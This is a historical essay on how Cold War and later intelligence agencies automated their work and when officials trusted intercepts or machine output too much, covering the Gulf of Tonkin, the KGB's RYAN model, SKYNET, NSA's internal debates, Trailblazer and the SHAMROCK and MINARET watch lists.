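Ferris saw more of GCHQ's records than any previous outside historian, but the agency did not let him discuss the technical side of codebreaking after 1945 or any reading of neutral and friendly governments' messages in that period. GCHQ's partners could also remove passages about themselves. Ferris told the PA news agency that about 5 percent of his work had been cut, the Jersey Evening Post reported. That figure excludes anything he was never allowed to see or write about. GCHQ most needed its largest computers for the subjects he could not discuss.

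The choice of examples also favours GCHQ. In *Profiles in intelligence*, Lomas (2022) interviewed Tony Comer, the agency's historian until 2020, who found the post-war case studies for Ferris. Comer looked for episodes, such as the Falklands War, in which GCHQ had played a significant part and about which it could release enough to tell a convincing story. He says the case studies also show some of the limits of signals intelligence, but these criteria would probably have excluded an expensive computer project that produced nothing.

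Even GCHQ's internal record is incomplete. Its classified histories stop in the early 1970s, and Comer had drafted at most a fifth of the next volume when he left. He said that how GCHQ chose its targets and analysed their messages in the last two decades of the Cold War "isn't written down".

Ferris writes that most Soviet ciphers were unbreakable and that the allies could not regularly read the Soviet government's most important messages. One large exception was a Soviet system for encrypting several voice channels at once, which mistakenly left some of them unencrypted. The British and Americans exploited this for thirty years. They also learned a great deal from who was communicating with whom, and some operators spent decades listening to a single Soviet division or corps. Much of GCHQ's success therefore came from experienced operators. Ferris could not discuss how much its codebreaking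 computers added.

Aldrich worked without privileged access, mostly from the files of departments that dealt with GCHQ. His evidence about purchases and budgets is good because they left papers in the Cabinet Office and the Treasury. For the same reason, outsiders know more about one unwanted ICL computer than about anything the IBM machines decrypted.

### Did Britain automate differently?

A smaller budget does not seem to explain GCHQ's late start with general-purpose computers, since it was spending heavily on special-purpose machines at the time. By the 1970s, it was buying a Cray only a year after NSA did. GCHQ may have had fewer expensive failures because it could watch NSA's projects before starting its own. No British equivalent of NOMAD, NSA's abandoned sorting machine, has become public, but that is weak evidence because GCHQ has released much less than NSA about its computers.

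The evidence for dependence is stronger. GCHQ made its own technical judgements, as its criticisms of COINS and ICL show, but it relied on American goodwill for much of its technology and intelligence. Historians disagree about how secure that goodwill was. Declassified UK reports that Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, temporarily cut off intelligence cooperation in 1973 in a quarrel over Britain's European policy, but History Today reports that signals intelligence cooperation survived the dispute intact.

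In the 1980s GCHQ's director, Peter Marychurch, asked a court to stop journalists revealing Zircon, which was planned as Britain's first signals intelligence satellite. He argued that the disclosure could make the United States lose confidence in Britain's ability to keep secrets and reduce cooperation that was "essential to the UK". The government cancelled Zircon after the Treasury objected to the cost.

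## When did agencies trust machine output or intercepts too much?

The secrecy around NSA and GCHQ also limited what their own customers could check. A minister or general normally saw only the finished English translation of an intercept, not the original message. Trusting the 1954 translation demonstration too much had mostly wasted money, but in August 1964 officials ordered the first American bombing of North Vietnam after putting too much trust in a few intercepts.

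### Two reported attacks in the Gulf of Tonkin

On 2 August 1964, three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox*, which was gathering intelligence in the Gulf of Tonkin. South Vietnamese crews had been raiding the nearby coast in an operation that the Pentagon oversaw. Almost an hour before the attack, American intercept stations gave Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol from aboard the *Maddox*, a translated North Vietnamese order to launch torpedoes. Johnson, the NSA historian, writes that Herrick came to rely on such reports "almost implicitly".

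Two days later the *Maddox* was back with a second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*. Marines at an intercept station in Phu Bai, South Vietnam, sent an urgent warning that three North Vietnamese boats had orders to prepare for military operations that night. The intercepted message named no target, but the marines assumed the destroyers were the target. The two ships zigzagged and fired at radar and sonar contacts for about four hours that night.

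The crews reported more than 20 torpedoes. NSA's in-house magazine, *Cryptolog* (1975), put the North Vietnamese force at about 13 torpedo boats with two torpedoes each, and three of those boats had been damaged on 2 August. The other ten could have fired at most 20 torpedoes, and only if all of them had been there. The article nevertheless described the attack as real. James Stockdale, a Navy pilot who searched at low altitude for more than 90 minutes, saw no boats. Herrick soon reported that a review "makes many reported contacts and torpedoes fired appear doubtful", and suggested a complete evaluation before any further action. He later added that he was certain the original ambush was genuine.

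Robert Hanyok, an NSA historian, concluded in a classified 2001 study that there had been no second attack. NSA released the study in 2005. The National Security Archive, a private research group in Washington, cites a *New York Times* report that senior NSA officials had resisted releasing it because they feared comparisons with the flawed intelligence used to justify the Iraq war. Hanyok restated his evidence in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006). Much of it consists of pairs of reports in which NSA or Phu Bai read a message as evidence of an attack and the Navy's station at San Miguel in the Philippines did not.

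| Subject of the message | Reading that suggested an attack | San Miguel's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Orders to North Vietnamese boats on 4 August | Prepare to attack (Phu Bai) | Refuel two of the boats |
| Losses in a battle | Two ships sacrificed (NSA) | Two comrades sacrificed |
| Contact with the enemy | "Khoai had met the enemy" (NSA) | An instruction for when they meet the enemy |
| Two aircraft | Probably North Vietnamese planes shadowing the destroyers (NSA) | Planes investigating a North Vietnamese merchant ship |

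The second message had the greatest effect. At about 4 p.m. in Washington, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, asked Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the Pacific commander, whether there might have been no attack. Sharp thought it was slightly possible, and they agreed to hold the air strikes until Sharp had definite information. Then Sharp received NSA's translation about the two ships. He told the Pentagon that it "pins it down better than anything so far", and McNamara let the strikes go ahead.

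San Miguel's version had contributed to Sharp's doubts. The White House noticed that the two translations differed and asked about it. President Lyndon Johnson recalled that experts told him "two comrades" could mean either two boats or two men. Hanyok says this was wrong, because the Vietnamese words *dong chi* (comrade) and *tau* (boat) are quite different. San Miguel would normally have attached the decrypted Vietnamese text to its report, so a linguist could have checked it to settle the question. The message was probably a late account of the fighting on 2 August.

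Another report should have raised doubts even sooner. Less than three and a half hours after its urgent warning, Phu Bai reported that the boats it had expected to attack were being towed away for repairs. At least one could not start its engines. NSA analysts suggested that boats from a base about seventy miles from the action must have attacked instead, but Hanyok found no intercept to support this. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008), the stations had heard boats and headquarters talking throughout the first attack but, suspiciously, heard no such traffic during the supposed second one.

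Historians still disagree about whether NSA misled the government on purpose. Hanyok thinks the agency's handling of the intercepts was "most likely deliberate", though he has no document that proves it. By his account, almost 90 percent of the intercepts that contradicted the claim of an attack never appeared in reports to the Pentagon and White House. San Miguel's full translation of the disputed message and the Vietnamese text it was made from are missing from NSA's archive, although comparable records survive.

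Louis Giles, NSA's director of policy and records, replied to the study in NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). He accepted that there was no second attack but denied that the agency had skewed or withheld anything. He said NSA had few trained Vietnamese linguists and could not contradict sailors who said they were under fire. One manager remembered that officials in Washington wanted to do their own analysis and "weren't overly interested in what we thought".

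Giles has a point about the disputed word, since both versions reached senior officials. But NSA had also attributed the attack to other boats without evidence, which is hard to explain by a shortage of linguists. Giles also argued that the intercepts had not decided the matter, quoting McNamara's 1968 Senate testimony. Hanyok checked the transcript and found that a friendly senator had supplied the words and McNamara had agreed. In the same exchange, McNamara called the intercepts one of the major factors. The timing of the decision on 4 August also supports Hanyok.

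Whatever NSA intended, officials acted on a translation that nobody had checked against the Vietnamese. NSA's analysts had asked the stations for the original messages, but these took hours to arrive, and the agency issued its first follow-up report without them. Officials could also have waited for aircraft to search for wreckage in daylight, as Herrick had suggested. McNamara later told senators that his evidence was of a "highly classified and unimpeachable nature", as if secrecy were a sign of accuracy.

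People, not computers, made the errors of translation and judgement. The director of the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote in 1967 that operators had also copied all the traffic by ear from Morse code, on typewriters. NSA's Johnson sees no deception by the White House, but thinks that the administration had already decided to expand the war and that another incident would have served the same purpose. If so, the intercepts determined when the United States bombed and how it justified the bombing publicly, more than whether it would fight. On 7 August, Congress passed a resolution letting the president use force in Southeast Asia, with only two senators voting against it.

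### The KGB's number

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, told KGB officers at a conference that the new American administration was preparing for war. He ordered them to watch for a surprise nuclear attack. This surveillance programme became known as RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". KGB officers abroad looked for signs that an attack was being prepared, while a computer model in Moscow compared Soviet and American strength.

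Most of what outsiders know about the model comes from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret American review that the government released in 2015 with many passages blacked out. According to the board, the KGB had the model running in 1979. It held 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, chosen according to what Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 employees kept it up to date. The model set American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of it:

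- **70:** a comfortable margin.
- **60:** enough to be safe from an American first strike.
- **45:** the Soviet score in 1984.
- **40:** the critical threshold, below which the KGB and the military would tell the political leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security.

The score could not have been as exact as it looked. If the model had underestimated American power by an eighth, the true Soviet score would have been 40 instead of 45. Experts could easily have made an error of that size when deciding how much a currency reserve counts against a missile. If the model had overestimated American power, the Soviet position would have looked worse than it was.

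Even a perfectly accurate score would have measured only relative strength. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever became decisively superior, and data on labour or budgets could not test that assumption. The board thought the Soviet Union really was vulnerable. American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their plans required. The model may therefore have been roughly right about Soviet weakness, but the KGB mistakenly treated that weakness as evidence of American intentions.

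The Politburo, the small committee that ran the Soviet Union, reportedly received the results every month. The board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because nearly all of them had trained as engineers, but admitted that the model's influence on them was "not clear". It found no evidence that the score was tied to military plans. The evidence that the Soviets trusted the computer too much is therefore limited to what the KGB built and who received the results, and no available record shows that the results led to a decision.

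### What the East German files add

The rest of RYAN looks less impressive in the files of the Stasi, the East German security ministry. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, introduces a translated selection. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) lists 292 signs for spies to look for in politics, the armed forces, intelligence, civil defence and the economy. Some involved activity in the White House car park. The KGB had earlier instructed its London office to find out about stocks in blood banks.

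In 1986 the Stasi reported that it could cover 226 of the indicators "to varying degree". Benjamin Fischer, a former CIA officer, found no sign that anyone had ranked them, given them numerical weights or decided how many would mean war. He also found references to software problems that apparently nobody solved. These findings are consistent with the American review, because the model of national strength and the list of indicators were different tools. But the files do not support the idea that a computer was turning spies' reports into a probability of attack.

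Some of the people involved saw the difficulties. In *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*, Markus Wolf (1984), the Stasi's head of foreign intelligence, recorded talks with Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence. Shapkin said that about a third of Western nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so an attack might not set off all the expected signs. He also worried that the large number of signs could deceive them. When he looked at East German computers, he warned that in Soviet experience such projects could fail if their software and basic design were not sound. Jones attributes this warning to Wolf, but Wolf's note lists it among Shapkin's suggestions.

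Collectors had little chance to correct the programme. To keep the list secret, the KGB gave its units abroad only tasks derived from it. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London secretly working for Britain, said that officers had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it. The reports then alarmed Moscow, which asked for more. The CIA (1997) concluded that memories of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941 had influenced RYAN. Those memories made a missed warning seem far worse than a false one.

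The KGB also discounted better evidence. It and the Stasi had well-placed agents at NATO headquarters, who supplied detailed knowledge of how the alliance would detect a Soviet attack and respond in time. According to Fischer, the two services decided that NATO could also use the same arrangements for an attack of its own. Many of the KGB's specialists on the United States had serious reservations about Andropov's views, but the programme kept growing and was still producing monthly reports in April 1989.

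### How frightened was Moscow?

The argument centres on Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. During the exercise, the Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The advisory board concluded that key Soviet leaders genuinely feared an American first strike and that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2015), which spent twelve years trying to get the board's review released, presents it as evidence that the war scare was real.

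Others think the danger has been exaggerated. Fischer describes Soviet leaders as "nervous but not to the point of shaking in their boots". In 1981 Andropov privately told the head of the Stasi that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war", though he added that he might be wrong. Colom Piella (2024) argues in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?* that RYAN was not yet operational during Able Archer and so could hardly have reported an attack. He concludes that there was no nuclear crisis.

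The chronology partly supports Colom Piella. The KGB set up its central RYAN division only in July 1984, and systematic East German collection began in 1985. But KGB headquarters had sent its London office instructions on what to report in February 1983, so some collection was under way before the exercise. Soviet leaders could also have been afraid without RYAN. There is fairly strong evidence that their fear was real, but weaker evidence that they expected an attack that November. Nothing made public so far shows that the computer model caused the alert.

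### "Weather beacon"

The West German armed forces' translators in Mannheim were more careful with their machine. ALPAC admired their computer-made glossaries, and the National Academy of Sciences included an account of their system as an appendix to ALPAC's report. In their own report, dated February 1965, the translators warned users not to accept the machine's output blindly, and gave "weather beacon" as an example.

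A term like "weather beacon" is difficult for any automatic glossary. A beacon can be a light, a fixed marker or a radio transmitter, and a weather beacon can be a coloured lamp that shows the forecast or a station that broadcasts conditions to pilots. A glossary may have the right equivalent for only one of these meanings, or may list only "weather" and "beacon" separately. The printed entry looks equally authoritative either way, so a reader needs the document itself to tell which meaning its writer intended.

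The Mannheim translators were well placed to catch such mistakes because they had the document in front of them and knew both languages. The machine suggested terms, and a person wrote every sentence. Admiral Sharp had none of these advantages when he read that two ships had been sacrificed. The warning shows that military users understood the risk before the ALPAC report, though it is not evidence that a bad glossary entry ever misled anyone in Mannheim.

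### Fifty-five million phones

A much later NSA project shows how a system with a tiny error rate can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Slides that Edward Snowden leaked and journalists published in 2015 describe SKYNET, an attempt to find al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan from mobile phone records. The software learned patterns of travel and calling from a few known couriers and scored other phone users by how closely their behavior matched those patterns.

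The slides report two false alarm rates, 0.18 percent for one version and 0.008 percent for an improved one. NSA had set both versions so that they missed half of the couriers. Applied to 55 million people, the first rate would wrongly flag 99,000 people and the second 4,400.

The share of flagged people who really are couriers depends on how many couriers there are, which nobody knew. The table tries two guesses.

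| Couriers among 55 million people | Couriers found | Share of flags that are correct, at 0.008% | Share correct, at 0.18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 1.1% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 10% | 0.5% |

Even with the better version, half of the flags would be correct only if Pakistan had about 8,800 couriers. Statisticians call the proportion of couriers in the population the base rate, and people often forget it when they hear that a test is 99.99 percent accurate.

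The published rates are also unreliable. NSA knew of only seven couriers, and it trained the software on six and tested whether it could find the seventh. It estimated false alarms from a sample of 100,000 phone users, so a rate of 0.008 percent means eight people. The couriers NSA had identified may have behaved differently from those it had not. The system gave one of its highest scores to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose work involved travelling to meet militants. He denied belonging to al-Qaeda.

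Some critics concluded in 2016 that SKYNET might have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people in drone strikes. Others replied that the slides describe a test and do not show that anyone chose targets from SKYNET's scores. Its operational use remains disputed, so it is not an established case of overtrust. Analysts could sensibly start with a list of 4,400 names if they checked each one against other evidence, but it would be terrible to use it as a list of targets.

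### When officials trusted too little

Officials also ignored sound evidence during the same events. NSA warned the Navy on 1 August 1964 that its patrols might be in danger. The next morning, after further intercepts, Herrick considered the patrol an "unacceptable risk" and headed out to sea, but then turned back towards the coast. The warnings were still useful, because his gun crews were ready when the boats came. Two days later, NSA's analysts gave too little weight to Phu Bai's accurate report that the boats were under tow, because it conflicted with a warning they had already accepted.

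American analysts made a similar mistake about the Soviet war scare. In December 1983 the CIA judged that Moscow was "playing up" the danger of war, according to a document published by the National Security Archive. Two joint estimates by the American intelligence agencies in 1984 firmly denied that Soviet leaders saw a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The advisory board later found that the analysts who wrote these estimates had explained away evidence that did not fit. The FBI had noticed that Soviet spies were collecting more information on American military plans from 1982, and that there was a marked increase in Czechoslovak efforts to detect war preparations, but these observations never reached those analysts.

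The board wanted estimates to set out each plausible explanation, with its probability and the consequences of wrongly rejecting it, rather than simply take the opposite view. If Washington treated real Soviet fear as propaganda, an aggressive exercise might increase the risk of war, whereas mistaking propaganda for real fear would probably lead to some unnecessary caution. An analyst could therefore think real fear was the less likely explanation and still advise care.

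Clear Cold War examples of agencies ignoring accurate machine output are harder to find, and the best candidates come from translation. The European Commission's translators spent far longer than engineers correcting SYSTRAN's output, but the results were equally intelligible, so much of the translators' work was unnecessary for readers who only wanted the content. The Air Force may also have paid for editing that its analysts did not need, though they accepted unedited translations only after the program had improved.

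Agencies may have trusted machines too little in many more cases than were recorded. When a clerk repeats by hand work a computer has already done correctly, the agency loses an afternoon of the clerk's time and probably keeps no record of it. An official who acts on a false report is more likely to leave a record, because the result can be a bombing raid and a Senate hearing.

### What the cases share

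In both the Tonkin and RYAN cases, decision-makers received a conclusion in a form they could not check. McNamara had an English sentence, and the Politburo had a percentage. Others could have checked the material, since San Miguel had the Vietnamese text and the KGB had specialists on America and agents inside NATO. Some of them had doubts, but none could hold up the process until those doubts were answered. Herrick came closest, with a message that delayed the air strikes for a few hours.

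Expectations also mattered in both cases. The real attack on 2 August made a second one easy to believe, and the memory of 1941 made a surprise attack seem plausible in Moscow. Expectations could also lead analysts to trust evidence too little. American analysts knew that their own government was not planning a first strike, and found it hard to believe that Soviet leaders feared one.

Experience did little to correct these beliefs. A month without a nuclear attack did not show the KGB that its indicators were useless, since the United States might not have decided to attack yet. Errors in a system like SKYNET also go uncorrected if nobody investigates the people it flags. Translators in Mannheim, however, could tell that a glossary entry was wrong as soon as they tried to use it in a sentence.

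Time pressure was much less consistent. Washington had only hours to decide about the Gulf of Tonkin, under a deadline it had set itself, while the KGB ran RYAN for eight years without resolving its basic problems. Overtrust did not depend on a computer either. The clearest case involved Morse code, typewriters and human translators, and how much Soviet leaders relied on RYAN's computer is still unknown.

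## How did automation change the agencies themselves?

The officials who misread the Tonkin intercepts in 1964 depended on operators, linguists and analysts whose jobs NSA was already reorganizing around computers. By the mid-1970s, these workers were arguing in *Cryptolog*, the agency's classified in-house magazine, about how the changes had turned out. Their articles describe the daily work more closely than the official histories do, but they may overrepresent complaints, since people tend to write to a staff magazine when they are annoyed.

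### Fifteen years after the trial

In November 1960, Cecil Phillips's group at NSA ran the first tests of the Morse operators' keyboard that became the AG-22. The group had great hopes that the keyboard would, within four or five years, change traffic analysis, the study of who is communicating with whom, when and how. Programs would edit and format the messages, so stations would have far fewer summaries to write and headquarters far fewer cards to punch. In the tests, the programs made about as many errors as people did.

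In an article that NSA (1976) reprinted in *Cryptolog* that March, Phillips wrote that the records computers generated from the AG-22 and its successor, IATS, were of "very poor quality", and that nearly everyone he had asked agreed. Codebreakers could not rely on getting a cipher text in a usable format. Phillips suspected that the programs no longer fitted the data as closely, that everyday traffic varied more, and that the operators in the 1960 trial had been unusually careful because they were taking part in an experiment. If he was right, the trial, like the 1954 translation demonstration but to a lesser degree, measured the system under conditions that ordinary work did not reproduce.

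Phillips wanted operators to summarise routine chatter, copy only the unusual parts in full and label messages more thoroughly. In September, NSA (1976) printed a reply from a colleague who expected this to make matters worse. Most American operators came straight from school and left the service with less than two years' experience on the job. They already had more targets than they could cover. On some problems, the chatter that Phillips wanted to shorten was all that analysts could read. The colleague wanted better programs and fewer labels, but Phillips had already doubted that NSA could spare enough good programmers.

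According to both articles, field analysts had once prepared messages for the computer by hand, but much of that work had passed to the operator. The operator was often the least experienced person involved and had to do the work while listening to a faint signal.

A third contributor, in an article that NSA published in October 1976, blamed efforts to save money. The writer recalled that operators fifteen years earlier had typed on six-ply paper and could go back to correct a letter they had been mishearing. A traffic analyst worked at the same station, checked the copy and helped train newcomers. Then Washington tried to reduce spending overseas, because foreign governments could exchange the dollars for American gold. NSA looked for ways to bring traffic analysts home, and later budget cuts eliminated their posts because headquarters seemed to have people doing the same job. The AG-22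 made the cuts look reasonable, since it was expected to deliver the traffic to headquarters almost at once. But an analyst in Maryland could not tell an operator in Germany on the spot that he was getting a letter wrong. NSA (1977) was still printing articles about the AG-22 the following June.

### New tools for linguists

People still translated the intercepts, but computers printed reference works for them. Arthur Salemme, the editor of an NSA magazine, described several in its September 1976 issue. A backward listing sorts words from their last letter, so a reader who has only "-VARK" can find "aardvark", which would be hard to do with an ordinary dictionary. Another list groups words by their repeated letters. It puts "aardvark", "eel" and "llama" together because each contains a double letter. This helps a codebreaker who knows that two neighbouring letters are the same but not what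 they are.

The lists narrowed a search, but a person had to finish it. A transcriber of Russian telephone calls told NSA readers about trying to identify one word missing from a recording. The transcriber tried adjective endings in a reverse dictionary and swapped letters that sound alike, but neither worked. Then the transcriber saw the English abbreviation "COB", for "close of business", in a memo and realized that the Russian word might also contain an abbreviation. The speaker had in fact fused a shortened adjective with a noun.

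Somebody also had to type the dictionaries into the computer. A user of NSA's computerised glossaries complained in the agency's October issue that computer specialists concentrated on clever ways to look things up, when the hard part was building the file. Managers told linguists to build the files themselves at a terminal. Senior linguists had no time, and unqualified helpers "almost invariably cause far more problems than they solve". Morse operators had also had to take on data entry, on top of a job that already took all their attention.

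A cheaper reform needed only a dictating machine and a typist. At a meeting of NSA translators in January 1975, one speaker said that dictating could double, triple or quadruple a translator's speed, and NSA reported that a linguist who had tried dictating to a stenographer in 1946 estimated that his output had doubled. These were personal estimates, and a Soviet translation centre with about 5,000 full-time staff expected a smaller gain. According to NSA, the centre expected 24,000 to 32,000 words a month from translators of the main European languages and 8,000 more from those who dictated, an increase of between a quarter and a third. Even that would have helped an agency short of linguists, without any progress in machine translation.

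NSA was short of linguists partly because it gave them little reason to stay. In May 1976 it published a complaint from a former linguist, by then a manager, that most people who remained linguists never rose above grade 12, while engineers, data systems analysts and cryptologists had better prospects. One senior manager considered translation "journeyman" work for high-school recruits. Computers had created some of the more prestigious careers, but the writer blamed managers who had never worked with a foreign language. Machines had not replaced the linguists, and NSA was still trying to hire more linguists when it had almost stopped hiring anyone else.

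### "Promise or delusion?"

In July 1975 NSA published a long review of *What Computers Can't Do*, a 1972 book by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Dreyfus thought computers could manage rote substitution and simple problems with complete rules. Chess was harder, because its rules are clear but lead to too many positions to search. He believed no program could translate language or recognise distorted speech as people do, because nobody can write down rules for doing so. He argued that AI researchers treated the world as a set of separate facts, whereas people have bodies, live among familiar things and notice what matters without first listing the facts.

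The reviewer found much of this persuasive but rejected the conclusion. Dreyfus had briefly considered and dismissed a machine that would start with as little knowledge as a baby and learn from human teachers. The reviewer thought the idea well worth pursuing. That turned out to be the better judgement, since today's systems learned to translate and transcribe speech from examples. They do so without bodies, which would have surprised both Dreyfus and the reviewer.

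The reviewer also worried that if AI research ended, NSA might lose benefits that were close at hand, including a "superintelligent terminal" possibly within five to ten years. NSA expected to need machines that could understand speech and text, but the Pentagon's research agency, which paid for much of the country's AI work, was being criticized for slow results. James Lighthill had made similar criticisms in Britain. The reviewer took both critics seriously but opposed using them "as an excuse to shut off A.I. research".

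The forecast was for 1980 to 1985. By then an analyst's terminal could search and edit files, but nothing on the market could understand ordinary speech or text in any general way. The forecast was wrong by decades, like Dostert's for translation. The reviewer had qualified it with "possibly" and had no machine to sell, but had also just read a careful account of why AI researchers' timetables kept slipping, and agreed with much of it.

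### From commissioning computers to buying them

In the 1950s NSA paid companies to invent what it needed, including for HARVEST and the research project LIGHTNING. NSA's museum calls the agency a "silent partner" of industry and credits its designs with starting many commercial lines of computers. Snyder complained that histories of computing left out the codebreaking agencies, partly because the agencies had to stay anonymous. Both accounts come from inside the agency. NSA's influence on industry seems to have had limits. LIGHTNING's contractors explored superconducting switches, tunnel diodes and thin magnetic films, but most of the industry went on to build computers from silicon chips.

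By 1976 NSA was building important systems from off-the-shelf products. TIPS, which let analysts search intelligence files, ran on a UNIVAC computer with Control Data tape drives, Honeywell minicomputers and Teletype Corporation terminals. NSA reported that TIPS held about 40 main files and 300 million characters. Military customers in Germany, Hawaii and South Korea could reach it through COINS, the network that GCHQ's director had described gloomily in 1969. The article gave the number of files and terminals but not the number of successful searches. It also said that the terminals were noisy and often far from analysts' desks, and suggested that analysts telephone a support unit, whose staff could run the search for them.

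The main reason for the change was probably the size of the commercial market. In 1955 few other customers wanted what NSA wanted, so it had to pay for the development. Twenty years later, banks, airlines and manufacturers were buying so many computers that suppliers could spread the cost of improving them. Budgets may have pushed in the same direction, since NSA's official history of the 1970s has a chapter on "downsizing". The agency still bought unusual hardware, such as the Cray-1 in 1976, which was a finished product but one that only a few organisations needed.

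### Trailblazer and ThinThread

At the end of the 1990s NSA faced a new flood of material from the internet and mobile phones. A small team inside the agency built ThinThread, a program that sorted data as it was collected and encrypted the identities of Americans. Its builders put the development cost at about $3 million. Michael Hayden, who became director in 1999, doubted that it could handle the full volume and chose Trailblazer, a much larger system that contractors would design and build. NSA dropped ThinThread in August 2001. The following year the contractor SAIC won a $280 million contract for part of Trailblazer.

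Trailblazer soon ran into trouble. According to *Report criticizes project's oversight*, a January 2006 article in The Vindicator, the first plan had more than 1,000 priority items, and three NSA divisions ran the project in turn, each with its own priorities. NSA's inspector general examined the first three years and found "inadequate management and oversight" of contractors, as well as overpayment. Hayden told the Senate in 2005 that costs had exceeded expectations by hundreds of millions of dollars and that the delays were worse than the overruns. NSA ended the project in 2006. Press estimates of the total cost run to more than $1 billion, but NSA has never published a full account.

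Three former NSA employees and a congressional staff member complained to the Defense Department in September 2002. More than two years later, the department's Inspector General finished a classified audit, *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004), which concluded that NSA was using resources inefficiently to develop a system that could not fully exploit the digital intelligence available. A heavily censored version became public in 2011.

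As it had with NOMAD in the 1950s, the agency hired a contractor before deciding what it wanted and then supervised the work badly. The audit does not prove that ThinThread would have succeeded. NSA never ran it at full scale, and its strongest advocates were the people who had built it. But ThinThread already existed, and NSA could have tested it for a small fraction of the price.

### SHAMROCK moves to tape

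From August 1945, American telegraph companies secretly gave copies of international telegrams to Army codebreakers, and later to NSA. The fullest account is *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, published in 1976 by the Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies for the Senate. It describes the operation, codenamed SHAMROCK, as probably the largest government interception programme ever to affect Americans. The companies' executives took part against their lawyers' advice, after asking the attorney general for protection. In 1947 the defence secretary, James Forrestal, assured two of the companies that they would not face prosecution.

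At first the companies supplied paper tape and microfilm, and people sorted the telegrams by hand. The sorters could recognise a foreign government's messages from codes in the heading, but the Church Committee (1975) explained at a public hearing that selecting telegrams by content was impractical by hand.

RCA Global began storing its telegrams on magnetic tape in 1963, and by 1964 NSA could select them by keyword. ITT World Communications switched to magnetic tape in about 1965. Couriers carried the tapes from New York to Maryland and back on the same day until November 1966. That month, the CIA rented an office in Manhattan, disguised as a television tape company, where NSA could copy the tapes. Western Union International, the third company, never used magnetic tape, and by then supplied little except its traffic with one foreign country.

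The companies had changed their storage for commercial reasons. NSA did not have to ask for new powers or sign a new agreement, and the companies never asked what the agency was looking for. Analysts still reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month in SHAMROCK's last two or three years.

### How the watch lists grew

NSA kept lists of names before it could search telegrams by computer. One senior official described a watch list as people, places or events for analysts to "keep in mind as they scan large volumes of material". In the early 1960s the lists included some Americans who had dealings with Cuba, and names connected with protecting the president.

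In October 1967 the Army asked NSA whether foreign governments were influencing American antiwar and civil rights groups. A senior NSA official called the request "unprecedented". Other agencies then sent NSA names, and the resulting list included about 1,200 Americans and American groups between 1967 and 1973.

| Source of names | American names, 1967–73 |
|---|---|
| FBI | About 950 |
| Secret Service | About 180 |
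| NSA | 50 to 75 |
| CIA | About 30 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 20 |

In July 1969 NSA gave the programme a charter and a codename, MINARET. The charter covered Americans whose activities might lead to civil disturbances, even without a foreign connection. It also required staff to keep NSA's name off the reports and to keep the reports out of the normal numbered series, so that the agency's ordinary files would not show what it was doing. The programme's lists peaked in early 1973, at 600 American and 6,000 foreign names.

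The Church Committee counted about 2,000 reports from the lists, including some on messages between two Americans. It found no evidence of significant foreign support or control. A separate drug list of 450 Americans produced about 1,900 more. The committee did not say how many reports came from SHAMROCK's tapes and how many from other intercepted links.

The names and the political demand for MINARET came from protest over Vietnam and civil rights. Computers made that demand easy to meet, because adding a name to a list took far less effort than assigning someone to read telegrams. Without the war, NSA would probably have had the same tapes but a much shorter list of Americans.

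Officials also used the method of collection as a legal defence. In 1973 the FBI's director, Clarence Kelley, argued that the collection was not electronic surveillance in the usual sense because NSA did not know in advance whose messages it would recover. The committee found this argument hard to defend because the FBI had supplied the names. NSA's new director, Lew Allen, similarly called the collection of Americans' messages "incidental and unintended". The computer scanned everyone's messages on a given link, but someone had deliberately specified which ones it should keep.

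### Courts, scandal and the 1978 act

The watch lists of Americans ended before the public knew about them. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups with no foreign link. The next year the government dropped a criminal prosecution rather than describe the lists in court. Allen suspended the reports in August 1973, the attorney general questioned their legality in October, and NSA stopped accepting Americans' names that autumn. The defence secretary ended SHAMROCK on 15 May 1975. NSA said the programme no longer produced valuable intelligence and the risk of exposure had grown.

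These were administrative decisions, and the committee warned that NSA could resume the watch lists whenever the executive ordered it to. It wanted Congress to define and limit the agency's work in a legal charter. Congress never passed one, but in 1978 it passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which set up a secret court. The government generally needed an order from that court to target a particular American inside the country, or to intercept wire messages to or from people in the United States when the interception took place there. Agencies also had to limit how they kept and shared information about Americans.

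The act regulated whom NSA could target far more tightly than how much it could scan. It would have forbidden most of what NSA did under MINARET unless the court approved it. But it left NSA largely free to intercept international radio and satellite traffic without the court's approval, as long as it was not targeting particular Americans in the country. The committee had compared this collection to a vacuum cleaner and asked what NSA should do with the Americans' messages it inevitably picked up.

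### Which failing projects ended sooner?

ALPAC, whose members came mostly from outside government, reviewed machine translation publicly and published its evidence, while NSA reviewed its own projects in secret. The record does not show that either kind of review was reliably quicker.

| Project | Began | Main review | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOMAD | 1951 | Inside government, secret | Cancelled in 1954 |
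| American translation research | First federal grants in 1954 | ALPAC, published in 1966 | Most university funding ended by 1970 |
| AG-22 and IATS records | Tests in 1960 | Arguments in a classified magazine | Still in dispute in 1977 |
| Trailblazer | About 2000 | Two inspectors general, secret | Cancelled in 2006 |

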